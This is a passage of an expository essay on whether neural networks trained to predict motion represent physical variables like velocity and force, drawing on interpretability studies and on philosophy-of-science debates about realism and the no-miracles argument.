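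A later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that forces may not help a network predict orbits. The researchers trained transformers about the same size as Vafa and colleagues' with a hundredth as many training sequences (100,000 orbits). They trained some of the transformers to report a physical quantity along with the next position. The table shows the average squared error over 128 predicted steps, with the standard deviation across three training runs.

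| Extra quantity in training | Squared error in position (AU²) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.08 ± 1.64 |
| Angular momentum | 0.14 ± 0.07 |
| Force | 4.88 ± 6.28 |

*Angular momentum* is proportional to the area that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out in a given time, so it is closer to Kepler's description than to Newton's. Training on it reduced the error in all three runs. Training on force showed no sign of helping, but the results varied too much to show that it does harm. In a larger comparison, angular momentum beat the plain network in all five runs. It beat the control, a quantity that changes during the orbit, in only three of the five, so the evidence that angular momentum helps because it stays constant is weaker.

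Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test, fine-tuning the plain network on 25 known forces per orbit. The average cosine of the angle between its predicted forces and the true ones was 0.34, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This poor result may be partly due to the test, which used a star about 100 times heavier than any in the training data. The researchers also took four other versions of the network, which predicted positions relative to the star, and fitted linear probes for acceleration to their activations without training the networks further. On new systems with masses in the training range, the probes' squared errors were about 99% of those from always predicting zero. Yet the same four networks predicted the planets' coordinates to within roughly 0.25 to 0.45 AU, on orbits with semi-major axes of up to 32 AU.

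## Whether a network that predicts motion needs velocity

A planet's last two positions are enough to predict its next one, so a network that predicts orbits doesn't need to be given a velocity and may not need to compute one. The clearest case is a body that swings gently back and forth, such as a pendulum, because its last two positions determine the next one exactly.

### Two positions instead of a velocity

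The position of a swinging body at time t is

x(t) = A cos(ωt + φ)

where A is the size of the swing, φ sets where it starts, and ω is how fast the body goes through its cycle, as an angle per second. For any two angles, cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos(a) cos(b). Setting a = ωt + φ and b = ωΔt and rearranging gives

x(t + Δt) = 2cos(ωΔt) · x(t) − x(t − Δt)

A and φ have dropped out, so the rule is the same for every swing with the same ω.

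Suppose the body goes through 60° of its cycle between observations. Then 2cos(60°) = 1, and the next position is the current one minus the previous one. Starting from 0 and 0.87, the rule gives 0.87, 0 and −0.87, which matches the sines of 0, 60, 120, 180 and 240 degrees (0, 0.87, 0.87, 0 and −0.87). The body is at 0.87 twice, once on its way out and once on its way back. The current position can't distinguish these two moments, but the previous position can, because it is 0 the first time and 0.87 the second.

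For other kinds of motion there is an approximate version, the *Störmer–Verlet rule*:

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a(t) is the acceleration, which follows from the position if the force does. This is the Newtonian method from the example of the planet. Gauckler, Hairer and Lubich (2017), in *Dynamics, numerical analysis, and some geometry*, trace it from Verlet's simulations of molecules in 1967 back to the astronomer Störmer in 1907 and to Newton's *Principia*. For a swinging body, the acceleration is −ω²x, so the rule multiplies the current position by 2 − (ωΔt)² instead of 2cos(ωΔt). At 60° per step this is 0.90 instead of 1, which is a bad error, but at 6° per step it is 1.98903 instead of 1.98904.

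Neither rule contains a velocity, though both need an extra position, which *Astrophysical Smooth Particle Hydrodynamics* (2009) describes as the price of leaving velocity out. The two positions together also fix the velocity. *On the exact discretization of the classical harmonic oscillator equation* (2009) gives a formula for recovering it, which for the current and previous positions becomes

v(t) = ω[x(t)cos(ωΔt) − x(t − Δt)]/sin(ωΔt)

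With ω = 1, this gives 0.5 for the body at 0.87 on its way out and −0.5 on its way back.

Now suppose a network stores the two positions and predicts the next by subtracting the previous position from the current one. No step computes a velocity, but the network still passes both tests. A linear probe will read the velocity with an R² of 1, because the velocity is a weighted sum of the stored positions. An intervention will also succeed. When the body is at 0.87 on its way out, the stored previous position is 0. Changing this to −0.43 raises the velocity in the formula from 0.5 to 1 and the predicted next position from 0.87 to 1.30, which is where a body with a velocity of 1 would go.

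It seems best to call velocity implicit in this network, not absent. Position and previous position describe the same state as position and velocity, in different coordinates. Gauckler and colleagues also give a form of the Störmer–Verlet rule that stores momentum and produces the same positions, so we can't tell from accurate predictions which form a network uses.

Some forces do give a network a reason to compute velocity. *A Magnetic Velocity Verlet Method* (2020) notes that forces that depend on velocity, such as damping, are harder to include in these rules. Simple damping only changes the weights. If the swing shrinks by 10% per step, the rule at 60° becomes 0.9 times the current position minus 0.81 times the previous one. But air resistance on a fast ball grows with the square of its speed, and a sum of two positions with fixed weights can't reproduce a square. The natural solution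 is to subtract the previous position from the current one, which gives the velocity in distance per step, and then square the result.

### A network that receives velocities

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tried to identify the method that small transformers use to predict a swinging body. They trained 25 networks of different sizes and gave them both positions and velocities. The exact rule for updating these is

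next x = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

next v = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt)

A network that uses this rule has to work out the rule's four multipliers from earlier observations. Kantamneni and colleagues looked in the activations for these multipliers and for the corresponding numbers in two approximate methods. They checked whether probes could read the numbers, whether networks that encoded them better also predicted better, how much of the variation in the activations the numbers explained, and whether changing them changed the predictions correctly.

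The exact rule did best on all four tests. Its multipliers explained up to 78% of the variation in a layer's activations, compared with 42% and 53% for the approximate methods. When the researchers replaced activations with ones rebuilt from the four multipliers alone, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing. The evidence was much weaker for damped swings, where the multipliers explained at most 16% of the variation.

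These networks did not need to compute velocity because it was in their input, and they may not have used it to predict position. The two-position rule needs only 2cos(ωΔt), which is the sum of two of the four multipliers. The velocities of a swinging body follow the same two-step rule as its positions. The researchers might therefore also have been able to read cos(ωΔt) from the activations of a network that did not use velocity to predict position.

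### Rolling balls in video models

Video models are a better test because they receive only pixels. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learn by filling in hidden parts of videos. VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs the missing pixels, while V-JEPA 2 predicts its own internal description of the missing parts.

Joseph and colleagues simulated 392 overhead clips of a ball rolling in a straight line, using eight directions, seven speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second and seven starting points. Each clip had 16 frames and lasted 0.67 seconds. Another 280 clips showed a ball accelerating from rest. The researchers fitted linear probes for the ball's motion at every layer. They also fitted probes to tell possible videos from impossible ones, such as those where an object vanished or changed shape.

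About a third of the way through the models, the probes for impossible videos improved sharply, from near chance (50%) to between 85% and 95% in V-JEPA 2. Joseph and colleagues call this region the *Physics Emergence Zone*. Probes could read the ball's speed from the early layers onwards, but its direction became reliably readable only in this zone. The early layers contained some information about direction, but it was scattered over patches of the image. After the transition, a probe could read the direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half.

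The researchers compared the models with a *physics engine*, the part of a video game that stores each object's position and velocity and updates them. They tested five assumptions about how a model that worked this way would represent motion.

| Assumption | What Joseph and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The model derives acceleration from velocity | Acceleration is readable as early as velocity |
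| It stores velocity as horizontal and vertical parts | Speed and direction fit better, and become readable at different depths |
| Different tasks share the same motion variables | The directions in activation space for heading and for physical plausibility are nearly perpendicular |
| Each variable takes up few dimensions | Heading takes up dozens |
| Each object's motion has its own place | Heading becomes readable from patches all over the frame |

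They concluded that the models' representations of motion are spread out and specific to each task, unlike those of a physics engine. This may well be right, but some of the five findings support it much better than others.

The finding about acceleration is weak because every accelerating ball started from rest. A ball that accelerates at 6 metres per second squared for 0.67 seconds has an average speed of 2 metres per second and rolls 1.33 metres. Doubling the acceleration doubles both numbers, so a probe could score well from the average speed or the distance alone. Clips with different starting speeds would separate acceleration from these two quantities. Even if the models encode acceleration itself, they could calculate it from three positions without computing velocity first, as was possible for the force on the planet.

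The best evidence that the network represents motion as speed and direction, rather than as horizontal and vertical velocity, is that speed and direction become readable at different depths. Joseph and colleagues also found neurons that respond most to one direction of motion and gradually less to others. But a neuron that tracked only horizontal velocity would look similar, because horizontal velocity is speed times the cosine of direction, and direction alone would account for 80% of its variation across the seven speeds in these clips.

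The two sets of directions overlapped no more than random sets of the same size, so heading and plausibility don't share a representation. But a model could still compute plausibility from heading and store the result in perpendicular directions, just as a network could compute a ball's landing distance from its speed and store the two numbers at right angles.

Another of their experiments is better evidence for separate representations. They blocked some of the connections that carry information between nearby parts of the video, but only in the layers where the transition occurs.

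| Blocked connections | R² for heading | Accuracy on impossible videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% |
| Short distances in space | 0.93 | 62.2% |
| Short distances in space and time | 0.14 | 61.7% |

The probes for impossible videos did equally badly whether or not a linear probe could still read the heading, so something other than the loss of heading probably made them worse.

### Counting the dimensions of a direction

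To count the dimensions that encode heading, Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe for heading, removed the directions it used from the activations, and fitted a new probe to what was left, repeating this until the probes failed. They had to remove 40 to 50 features in the transition zone and up to 80 near the output.

This procedure can count too many dimensions. Suppose an activation has two entries, v + n and n, where v is a velocity and n is an unrelated number with half the standard deviation of v. A probe can read v perfectly by subtracting the second entry from the first. Deleting the direction it used leaves only the sum of the entries, v + 2n, and another probe can still predict v from this with an R² of 0.5. The procedure therefore counts at least two dimensions, even though deleting the first entry alone would remove v completely.

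The same is true in larger activations. The researchers described heading by its sine and cosine. Deleting two directions, one along which the activations covary with the sine and one along which they covary with the cosine, would reduce the R² of every linear probe for heading to zero on the same clips. The high count shows that probes can read heading in many ways, not that heading needs dozens of dimensions.

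Steering gave a similar result when Joseph and colleagues tried to turn all the headings to 90 degrees. The average error started at 82.9 degrees. It stayed above 50 degrees when they used the directions from up to five probes, and fell to 11.9 when they used 20. They measured these errors with another probe, trained on different clips, so the result shows that steering changed the heading that probes decode, but not that it changed the model's predictions.

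A single quantity can also take up several dimensions because its values lie along a curve. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes an example from 2026. The researchers trained a network on *mountain car*, a simulation in which a car rolls in a valley and can accelerate left or right. The network predicted the next image from the car's current state and the chosen action. When they plotted the activations for different car positions, the points formed a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other.

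Moving an activation along the string moved the car smoothly up and down the hill in the predicted image. Moving it in a straight line between two points on the string garbled the image or made the car jump to another place where the line crossed the string. The network therefore used position as a single variable but didn't represent it as a single direction. Goodfire's analysis covers only position, so it doesn't show how the network represents momentum. It does suggest that a failure to steer along one direction is poor evidence that a model has no compact variable.

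### Changes that reach the prediction

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, extended the work on impossible videos to a smaller VideoMAE model with 12 layers. Adding a single direction to the activations made a probe classify every video as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe classify every video as possible. But the direction came from that same probe, so adding enough of it was bound to change the probe's output. Alam also found that the change had no effect when made after layer 5, and took this as a sign that the model represents physics in the earlier layers. But the probe was at layer 5, so no change in a later layer could have affected it.

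Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, instead checked the model's own predictions. They built a flat world in which two discs move at constant velocity and an observer sees them along 128 rays, so each frame is a row of 128 brightness values. They trained a transformer with 25 million weights to predict the next row. Probes could read the discs' positions and velocities well. The researchers then moved one disc in the simulator without changing its velocity, and tried to make the same change inside the network.

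Steering along the probes failed to produce the right next row. The researchers also trained a map in the opposite direction, from the simulator's positions and velocities to the network's activations. When they used this map to overwrite the activations at one layer, the remaining layers produced the right next row for the changed world.

Brodjian and colleagues compared layers and found signs that the network shifts its recent frames and gradually refines a picture of the next one. The map from the simulator worked because it approximated this partly refined picture. The process resembles the two-position rule, which predicts that, without acceleration, a disc will move as far in the next step as it did in the last. The network could apply the rule to whole rows of pixels without computing the discs' positions or velocities.

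The same kind of transformer behaved differently when trained on Othello, building a representation of the board in its middle layers. Brodjian and colleagues attribute such differences to whether compressing what a network has seen into the simulator's variables helps it predict well. An Othello player has to account for every earlier move, and the board is a compact way to do so. For a disc at constant velocity, the last few frames usually contain all the information needed for prediction, so a network gains little from converting them into a position and a velocity.

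### Networks that choose their own variables

Earlier researchers forced networks to compress their data and then looked at which variables the networks encoded. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduced SciNet, a network that compresses observations into a few neurons and answers questions using only those neurons' values.

In the best-known SciNet experiment, the network received the angles of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth and predicted them for the following weeks. It stored the state in two neurons and could update each one only by adding a fixed number every week. After training, its typical error was below 0.4% of a full circle. The two neurons contained combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although all the data described the view from Earth.

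The restriction on updates explains much of this result. In the simulation, both planets moved in circles at constant speed, so the angle of Earth around the Sun grew by about 6.9 degrees a week and that of Mars by about 3.7. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards when seen from Earth, so adding a fixed number to its angle in the sky would not work. The sum and the difference of the two Sun-centred angles also grow steadily, so the network could use combinations instead of the angles themselves. Iten and colleagues say that what makes a good representation is the researcher's choice, not a property of the physical system. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a later network that learned equations as well as variables and again found combinations of the Sun-centred angles.

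SciNet had no variable for the planets' speeds. These never changed, so training could store them in the fixed weekly steps. Another SciNet received 50 positions of a damped pendulum and predicted its position at a later time, also without storing velocity. Of its three neurons, one stored the strength of the damping, one stored the spring constant (which sets the frequency), and one stored nothing. These two numbers were enough because every pendulum in the data started in the same way. If the starting points had varied, the network would have needed to store more.

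In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the next two frames of a video from the current two, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. To count the variables in the activations, they measured how quickly the number of neighbouring activations grows with distance. Doubling the distance gives about 4 times as many neighbours if the activations lie on a two-dimensional surface, and about 16 times as many if they fill four dimensions. They then trained a second network to compress the activations into one number per variable.

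For a double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from another, Chen and colleagues found the right number of variables, four. Physicists would usually choose the two angles and the two angular velocities. But the researchers had rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so part of the physics was already in the method. A later paper, *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), reports unrounded estimates of 3.52 for their method and 4.02 for a newer one. For an elastic pendulum, which needs six variables, the estimates were 4.46 and 6.00.

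The four numbers weren't the textbook variables. Chen and colleagues had to train another small network to recover those, and its errors were about 10 degrees for the angles and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the angular velocities. They point out that the textbook choice isn't the only one, and suggest that kinetic and potential energy could describe a single pendulum instead. These energies don't show which way the pendulum is swinging, though.

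Later researchers added constraints to get more familiar variables. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that unconstrained variables were highly disorganised, and that requiring them to change smoothly over time made them more coherent. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* found variables that changed continuously, including one that fell as the pendulum's angle rose. So networks find roughly the number of variables a system needs, but how closely those variables resemble position and velocity depends on the constraints researchers add.

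### Readable, used and reusable

"The network represents velocity" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that velocity can be decoded from the activations. This is true of the video models, Brodjian and colleagues' network, and any layer that contains two successive positions. Since velocity follows from the positions, it would be surprising if it couldn't be decoded from a network that predicts motion well.

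To test the stronger claim that the network uses velocity, a researcher has to change the velocity without changing the position, then check the predicted motion. The network that stores two positions also passes this test, so passing shows only that the prediction depends on information equivalent to velocity. Brodjian and colleagues changed positions, and Joseph and colleagues checked their changes with a probe, so neither experiment directly tests whether a network uses velocity. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) reviews this research and describes physical information as readable but only "sometimes functionally used".

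The strongest claim is that velocity is a separate variable that several parts of the network share, as in a physics engine. Suppose a network is shown a 1 kg ball rolling at 6 metres per second towards a wall 3 metres away, and must predict the next frame, the time until impact (0.5 seconds) and the energy of the impact (18 joules). If the claim is true, halving the velocity inside the network should halve the distance the ball moves by the next frame, raise the predicted time to 1 second and lower the predicted energy to 4.5 joules. If only the next frame changes, the network uses that velocity to predict frames and computes its other answers in some other way.

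Training a network only to predict the next frame does little to encourage a shared representation of velocity, because only one task would use it. Its absence is therefore weak evidence about whether velocity is a real property of the ball, and only somewhat better evidence about what a network with more varied tasks would learn.

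## The argument from predictive success

Networks predict motion, protein shapes and text so well that many people think they must have learned real structure in the world. Philosophers have long made the same argument about scientific theories. In 1975 Hilary Putnam wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". *Realism* is the view that the terms of a successful theory, such as "electron", refer to things that exist independently of the theory. Its main rival, *instrumentalism*, treats such terms as tools for prediction that need not refer to anything.

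### Putnam's premises

In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's summary, Putnam's *no-miracles argument* goes roughly as follows:

1. Scientific theories make accurate predictions, including predictions of things that nobody had observed before.
2. If these theories were very far from the truth, their success would be a miracle.
3. An explanation without miracles is better than one with them.
4. So the best theories are approximately true, and the things they mention exist.

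The two conclusions in step 4 are that a successful theory is approximately true and that the things it refers to exist. Engineers use relativity to correct the clocks on GPS satellites, and the fact that GPS works is a reason to think relativity is approximately true. That physicists who talk about electrons are talking about something real is a further claim. A theory can be approximately true even when it is doubtful that the things it refers to exist, as may be the case with Newton's theory of forces.

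Even the claim about truth depends on how common true theories are. Suppose 95% of approximately true theories make successful predictions and only 5% of false ones do. If one theory in 1,000 is approximately true, a million theories will include 950 successful theories that are true and 49,950 that are false, so fewer than 2% of the successful theories are true.

The philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann answered this problem by looking at how often theories in a field succeed. If 32% of them do, and true theories succeed 95% of the time and false ones 5%, then 30% of all the theories are true, and 89% of the successful ones are. But the result is very sensitive to the success rate of false theories. If that rate is 30% instead of 5%, only 3% of the field's theories are true, and 9% of its successful ones are. Most objections to Putnam's argument are reasons to think that false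 theories succeed fairly often.

### Networks in place of theories

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations of networks to mention only real things. By their standard, "the aether pushed the pen off the desk" would fail as an explanation even if it described every step. Since nobody can directly test whether a feature is real, they adapt Putnam's argument, replacing the theory with a trained network. Networks condense data and make accurate predictions about new cases, for example when they recognise images or write code. They argue that this success would be a miracle if the networks' internal variables and computations didn't correspond at least roughly to things and laws in the training data, and so in the world.

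This version assumes that the parts of the network are about something. Putnam could take the equivalent premise for granted because physicists say what "electron" is supposed to mean, but nobody does this for a direction in activation space. Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* that general-purpose networks with few theoretical constraints don't meet the conditions for scientific representation, because their users don't interpret the parts in a way that would connect them to a target. Kieval thinks that building theory into a network's design could make up for this.

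*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) weakens the conclusion by arguing only for *quasi-representations*, which would be representations if they were about something. It uses the weather-forecasting system GraphCast as an example. Instrumentalists could accept the weaker conclusion, which makes it easier to defend but less useful to anyone who hopes to learn about the weather from GraphCast's features.

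The argument also assumes that structure in the training data is structure in the world. A network that identifies fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them can label new photographs from the same collection very well. Its success is no miracle, but it has learned how people photograph fish. Sullivan also warns that networks may relate their variables through loose correlations instead of causes. She notes that a well-known network for detecting skin cancer learned from resized and altered versions of the images that dermatologists see.

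Finally, the accuracy of the whole network doesn't show what its individual features represent. If the ball network predicts landing points accurately, something in it must carry the information that determines the distance, but that could be speed and angle, two positions, or a large table. The orbit network was also extremely accurate, yet it failed the force test.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's other version of the argument is about researchers' explanations of a network. They assume that every successful network contains an *ur-explanation*, an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Suppose a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and these activations meet Harding's conditions for representation when researchers intervene on them. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

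This argument is better than Putnam's in one respect, because researchers can look at every activation, whereas physicists can't look at electrons. But it again assumes that activations represent something, and also that there is only one ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that the ur-explanation is unique, but the no-miracles argument doesn't show this. Méloux and colleagues found many working explanations of one tiny network.

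Their example of a faithful explanation is the 2023 account of the network that does clock arithmetic, although that account did not explain how one layer multiplies waves. An explanation can therefore predict a layer's output well without showing how the layer computes it. Even a completely successful explanation would only show which variables the model uses. Connecting those variables to the world would require the other version of the argument.

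### Successful theories that scientists abandoned

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that were successful in their time but whose central terms, according to later science, referred to nothing. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the *phlogiston* that burning bodies were supposed to release, the heat fluid *caloric*, and the *ether* that was supposed to carry light waves. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose terms do refer to something real, there are half a dozen whose terms don't.

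Realists replied that many of these theories never predicted anything new. This is fair for the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids, but not for caloric or the ether. Newton's formula for the speed of sound gives about 290 metres per second in air at 20 °C, but the true value is 343. Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected the formula in 1816 by reasoning that a sound wave squeezes caloric out of the air and so warms it. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which he combined with an ether, implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Nobody expected such a spot, but François Arago looked for it and found it.

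In *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, Votsis asks whether a network's features can fail the way caloric did. He uses "feature" mostly for the variables that people feed into a network or extract from its data. He argues that such a feature can't be empty, because it is by definition a measurable quantity. But it can *mistarget*, meaning it measures something other than what people intended.

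The same distinction applies to directions in activation space. The value z in the ball network is a definite number for every clip, so its existence is not in doubt. But a researcher who calls it "speed" when it tracks distance is wrong about what it represents. Laudan's history therefore casts doubt only on the names that researchers give to features and the theories they build on those names.

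Scientists often repair a concept instead of dropping it. The concept of a planet once included the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. Galileo divided the concept of speed into average and instantaneous velocity. Votsis suggests that engineers likewise try systematically widening or narrowing the set of things a feature applies to. A researcher with a badly named direction would then look for inputs where the name doesn't match the direction's value.

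### Survival of the successful

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered a different explanation of predictive success in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Mice run away from cats because mice that didn't run left few descendants. This explanation doesn't require a mouse to see correctly that cats are its enemies. Similarly, scientists discard theories that predict badly, so the surviving theories predict well whether or not they are true.

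Training is a very direct form of selection, since each adjustment of the weights keeps what reduces the error. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) applies this idea to individual features. A language model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if and only if the distinction helps it predict the next word. Some of the resulting features match no human concept. Others, such as one for refusing to answer, concern the model's own task rather than anything outside it.

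Realists object that selection explains why all the surviving theories have been successful, but not why any one of them keeps succeeding. Suppose 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. On average, one of them will get all ten right. Selection fully explains this person's record, but they have only an even chance of guessing the next toss correctly. The ball network, by contrast, keeps predicting well on clips not used in its training.

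Statisticians can explain some of this continued success without mentioning truth. Suppose training chooses among N rules, fixed in advance, by testing them on n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of every rule on new examples from the same source differs from its error rate in training by no more than

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

For a million rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this is 3.1 percentage points. A rule that does well on that many examples will almost certainly do well on more of the same kind, whatever its parts refer to. The coin guessers fail because there are 1,024 of them and only ten tosses.

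But this formula is usually no help for large networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights can implement up to 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ rules, and the formula gives no guarantee until there are more than 11 million examples. Freeborn describes a well-known 2017 experiment that shows the same limitation. Large networks could learn completely random labels for their training examples, which gave them no ability to predict new labels, yet the same kinds of network predicted well after training on real labels. Selection for low error was equally severe in both cases, so the difference must come from regularities in the real data, together with training's tendency to find them.

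Putnam's argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. A network's success on new examples is good evidence that it has picked up some regularity in their source, but much weaker evidence that any particular feature corresponds to any particular thing. Success under conditions that training never selected for, such as throws at 15 degrees for a network trained only on throws at 45, is better evidence, because neither selection nor the formula above gives a reason to expect it.

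### Useful patterns that people can't see

Some regularities that networks use are invisible to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues studied image classifiers, which anyone can fool by changing the pixels of a photograph so slightly that it looks the same. They suggested that these changes work because classifiers rely on real but fragile patterns. For a two-way choice with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they counted a feature f as useful if

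average of y · f(x) > 0

so that its sign tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is *non-robust* if this average no longer stays above zero once an opponent has made the worst possible small change to each image x.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tested whether image features that people can't see carry real information. The researchers took photographs in ten classes, altered each one slightly until a trained classifier put it in the next class on the list, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the labels look wrong. For example, every dog might be labelled "frog". A new classifier trained only on these photographs was right about 44% of the time on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Since everything people can see in the training photographs pointed to the wrong answer, the new classifier must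 have learned from the tiny changes.

Later work limits this result. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed small changes to images that fooled a classifier but taught a new one nothing about real photographs, so not every weakness of this kind comes from a useful pattern. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues found that non-robust features were of little use to networks that learned in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), Cameron Buckner suggested that some of the patterns may be like a lens flare, which comes from light interacting with the camera. A flare isn't an object in the scene, but someone who understands lenses can use it to work out where the Sun was.

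Non-robust features support the realist's claim that success requires a real regularity. They predict the labels of photographs that the network has never seen, and a second network can learn them from the changes that fooled the first. But they are also evidence that a classifier can succeed without using ears, fur or anything else that people would name. Tests with new cameras and new ways of collecting images could show whether these features describe animals or only photographs of animals. The results of Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that many non-robust features are tied to one kind of task.

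### What survives a change of theory

John Worrall tried to accept both Putnam's argument and Laudan's history in *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?* (1989). Building on Poincaré, he argued that successful theories are often wrong about what things are but right about how they are related. His main example is Fresnel, who calculated how much light a surface such as glass reflects. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane of the incoming and reflected rays, the reflected wave's height as a fraction of the incoming wave's is, apart from its sign,

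sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

where i and r are the angles of the ray outside and inside the glass. For i = 30° and ordinary glass, r is 19.5°, the ratio is 0.24, and the glass reflects 5.8% of the light's energy.

Fresnel thought that this formula described vibrations in an ether. James Clerk Maxwell later explained light in terms of electric and magnetic fields, and physicists eventually gave up the ether, but the formula follows unchanged from Maxwell's theory. Fresnel had the relations right, which explains his success without a miracle.

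Votsis gives a similar account of caloric. Its supporters thought adding heat to a body adds caloric particles, which push each other apart, making the body expand. Modern physicists say the added energy makes the body's ordinary particles collide harder. In both accounts, more heat increases the body's internal pressure and volume. But not every abandoned theory leaves behind such an exact formula. Structural realists also have to say in advance which relations they expect to survive. Otherwise, they can simply pick the ones that did.

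For a network, structural realism means that a set of features can be right about the world only in how the features relate to each other. Consider a ball on a spring, with units chosen so that position x and velocity v obey

rate of change of x = v, and rate of change of v = −x

Suppose a network has two features, x and v, that obey these equations, as position and velocity would. The equations alone can't show which feature is the position, because one can swap their roles, as in Hamiltonian mechanics. The pair X = v and V = −x obeys the same equations, since X changes at the rate −x, which is V, and V changes at the rate −v, which is −X. To identify the position, the researcher has to look at how the features connect to the network's input. The position is the feature that a single sharp image of the ball determines.

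The mathematician Max Newman raised a more serious problem in 1928, in reply to Russell's view that people know only the structure of the physical world. If any relation may count, then any large enough collection of things has any structure you like. For example, suppose the network for clock arithmetic adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours and has one internal state for each hour. There are more than 10¹⁸⁴ ways to pair the states with the hours, and all of them preserve addition if a researcher may choose a pairing first and define "addition" on the states afterwards.

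If addition must be the operation the network itself performs on its states, only 112 pairings of states with hours work. Each can be turned into any other by multiplying every hour by a fixed number. For example, doubling turns 3 + 5 = 8 into 6 + 10 = 16, which is also correct. The claim that the network has the structure of clock arithmetic is then highly informative, although only the inputs and outputs can settle which of the 112 pairings to use. Sutter and colleagues' very flexible maps succeeded on untrained networks for much the same reason that Newman's arbitrary relations succeed.

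### Real regularities in pieces

Freeborn's account is also structural: understanding depends on whether a system's internal model preserves the relations that matter for some property. In one of Freeborn's experiments, a small network learned from 262,144 points in space, each labelled with a number that is zero on the surface of a ring. The trained network's output was zero on a surface with exactly one hole, like the ring, although the training data contained no explicit information about holes. The network got the overall shape right, even though it built the surface out of many flat pieces.

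Another experiment shows that a good fit is weak evidence about a network's variables. Freeborn trained two systems on a small set of Tycho Brahe's records of Mars. One learned curves for the planet's position in the sky over time. The other had to place Mars on an ellipse around the Sun and move it according to Kepler's rule of equal areas. Both fitted the observations, but only the second had a variable for eccentricity, because Freeborn had built ellipses into it. It estimated the eccentricity at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093.

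According to Freeborn's *fractured understanding hypothesis*, networks often track real regularities, but typically in disconnected pieces. Their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject and may mix several factors, and a rule that works for one range of inputs can abruptly be replaced by a different rule outside it. For example, language models do arithmetic with rules of thumb that fail more often as the numbers get larger. Freeborn thinks such disconnected solutions are common because training finds them easily and, once the error is low, there is little pressure to replace them with something more unified.

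This affects what each success is evidence for in the no-miracles argument. If Newton's laws correctly predict a cannonball's path, that also supports what they imply about the planets, because the same laws cover both. Freeborn, using a term from Votsis, calls a theory *monstrous* if its parts give each other no such support. If the ball network used one rule for slow throws and an unrelated one for fast throws, 10,000 correct predictions about slow throws would be no evidence that it was right about fast ones.

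A network can also move from memorising answers to using a regularity that covers new cases. Freeborn trained one to add on the 113-hour clock, using 60% of all possible pairs of numbers. It soon learned these pairs almost perfectly but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. Much later in training, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. By then, the scores it gave to possible answers were organised around the sum of the two numbers, so its answers depended on the same regularity whether or not it had seen the pair. The change depended on a penalty for large weights, which favours simpler solutions, and on addition having a simple rule to find.

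## Agreement between separately trained models

The accuracy of one network is weak evidence about what its individual features describe, but agreement between several networks might be stronger evidence. If two networks with different designs learn the same feature from different data, the world they both learned about could explain the match. Many researchers therefore treat agreement as evidence that a feature describes the world. The argument works only if the networks have nothing else in common that would make them agree.

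### Thirteen ways to count molecules

Physicists came to accept atoms partly because of an argument like this. In *Les Atomes* (1913), Jean Perrin listed thirteen ways to estimate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance. The estimates ranged from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

One method uses tiny grains in water, which drift about because water molecules keep hitting them. According to a formula of Albert Einstein's, the average squared distance that a grain drifts along one axis is

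RTt / (3πηrN)

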